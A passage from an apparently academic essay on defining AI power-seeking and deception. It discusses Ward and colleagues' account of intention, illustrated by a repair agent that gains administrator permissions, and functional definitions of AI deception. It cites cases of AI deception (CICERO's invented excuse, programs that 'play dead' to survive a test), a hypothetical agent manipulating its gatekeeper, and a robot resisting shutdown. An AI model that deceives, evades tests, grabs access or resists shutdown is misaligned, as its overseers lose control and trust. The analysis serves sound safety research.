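*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, offers a different middle position, based on the reasons for an agent's choice rather than its training history. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he still would if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

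The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. A *setting* fixes everything that chance decides. The agent intentionally causes outcomes O in a setting e if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings W for each variable in Y, with e among the settings for O, such that:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held in W at the values it has under π]

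Here U is the agent's utility and E is the expected value. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does, and the right side is the expected utility of the alternative if the chosen outcomes were guaranteed. The definition also requires that no smaller choice of Y or W satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects.

In the running example, action A fixes 90% of faults and action B, which uses ordinary access, fixes 50%. Suppose that out of every 100 faults, both actions fix 50, only A fixes another 40, and neither fixes the last 10. If the agent values only fixes, always taking A is worth 0.9 and always taking B is worth 0.5. If B came with administrator permissions for the 40 faults that need them, it would also be worth 0.9, and the inequality would hold. If B merely added A's line to the log, it would still be worth 0.5. So the agent intends to gain administrator permissions,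 but not to write in the log.

The condition on settings also makes the verdict more precise. Holding the permissions fixed for fewer than those 40 faults would leave B worth less than 0.9, and holding them fixed for the other 60 as well would add nothing. The agent therefore intentionally gains access in 40 cases out of 100, even though it takes A every time.

This calculation treats the causal model as the agent's own picture of its situation, and the habit-driven agent may have no such picture. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if Γ(M), the policy it adopts in situation M, changes when someone guarantees that outcome, again using the smallest sets that make a difference. To test this, the company could freeze the agent's weights and truthfully tell it that every session now comes with administrator permissions. If A is slightly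 slower than B, an agent that takes A for the access should switch to B, while one that takes A out of habit should keep taking it.

Unlike the devaluation test described earlier, which made access useless, this test gives the agent access without its having to take A. An agent that wants power for its own sake and one that wants access only for the repair should both stop taking A, so both count as intending to gain access. Ward and colleagues want this result. In their example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first.

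On the six cases, this definition largely agrees with the motivational one. The installer bug doesn't count as power-seeking, because unused access has no effect on the agent's utility. The fixed habit doesn't count on either kind of machine. The new plan counts if the agent would drop it on learning that it already had the manager's authority. The duplicate gets the same verdict as the original, and the verdict on the imitator depends on how the imitator itself responds. Its advantage over the motivational definition is that an observer can reach these verdicts without first finding a goal inside the system.

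The CoinRun example shows most clearly how this approach differs from the etiological one. Training selected the original agent's behaviour because it reached the coin. But Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its policy, because the agent kept running even when the coin was right in front of it. By the same test, an agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get them. A behaviour's selected function can therefore be to produce an outcome that the agent doesn't intend.

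The two approaches agree more closely if Γ stands for the whole training process, which *Discovering Agents* already treats as an agent. The agent and its training together would then behaviourally intend to gain access, provided that A has some drawback, even if the finished agent takes A by habit. This extends the definition, and Ward and colleagues do not give this verdict themselves.

Their own tests also show how easily the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, because it named the explosive, or changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A note about its new permissions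 might similarly suggest to the repair agent that someone is watching them. The proof that the behavioural version matches the formal one also assumes an agent that makes the best choice under every change, and it is unclear how closely language models meet this assumption.

### The precedent of deception

Researchers who study deception by AI systems have faced a similar choice, because human deception normally involves an intention to create a false belief. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) avoid the question of intention by adapting a definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X, but X is false. For example, some female fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that come.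 A male's approach benefits the female, who gets a meal, and would be appropriate if the flash meant that a mate was there.

Kenton and colleagues add that withholding a signal can be deceptive, since people want AI systems to cooperate with them. They prefer this *functional* definition to one that requires intention because ascribing intentions to AI systems is hard now and may remain so.

Because they require a benefit, an untrue statement that gains the AI nothing counts as a mistake rather than deception. They suggest measuring the benefit by the objective used in training, such as higher reward, or by the objective that the system seems to pursue in unfamiliar situations. Developers can measure the reward, whereas biologists have to infer benefits from evolutionary fitness. The definition is functional but not etiological, because the benefit doesn't have to explain why the system behaves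 this way. A false statement that raises the reward by luck the first time counts as deceptive, even though training has not yet selected for the behavior.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, give a definition closer to a historical one. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to bring about some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals. In an appendix, they say that the false beliefs are systematically related to promoting "some outcome involved in the AI system's training or functioning".

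One of their examples, an experiment on digital evolution, fits the selected-effects theory very well. A test removed the variants of a program that copied themselves fastest, and the programs evolved to "play dead" during the test and so survived it. We can naturally say that playing dead was for passing the test without supposing that the programs had plans.

Other examples fit less well. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, went offline for ten minutes during a game and later told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a lie and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by winning the player's trust. The excuse would have a selected function only if earlier excuses of this kind had helped CICERO and been strengthened as a result. CICERO could instead have learned the excuse from human players' messages. Park and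 colleagues' phrase "training or functioning" allows for either selection or present usefulness.

The general strategy also applies to power. A definition can exclude accidents without requiring intention, as long as it requires a regular pattern that serves some outcome involved in training. Kenton and colleagues also define manipulation functionally, and one of their main concerns is an agent that manipulates a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom to act. That would be a gain in power, although they do not define power-seeking.

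The benefit requirement carries over less well. Many false statements do nothing for the speaker, so requiring a benefit rules out a lot of errors. But power is by definition useful for many goals, so almost any gain in power is a potential benefit. To exclude the installer bug, the requirement must concern the benefit the system actually got from the power. To exclude a lucky accident that did help with a repair, it must also concern what happened in earlier cases, as the etiological definition does.

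A deceptive signal is misleading even if someone authorised it, but a system that gains power may be doing exactly what the company asked for. A functional definition therefore needs a further clause about what people intended the system to do, like the one in Carlsmith's definition, to pick out the worrying cases. The training history can't supply that clause, because the same habit with the same history may be allowed at one company and forbidden at another.
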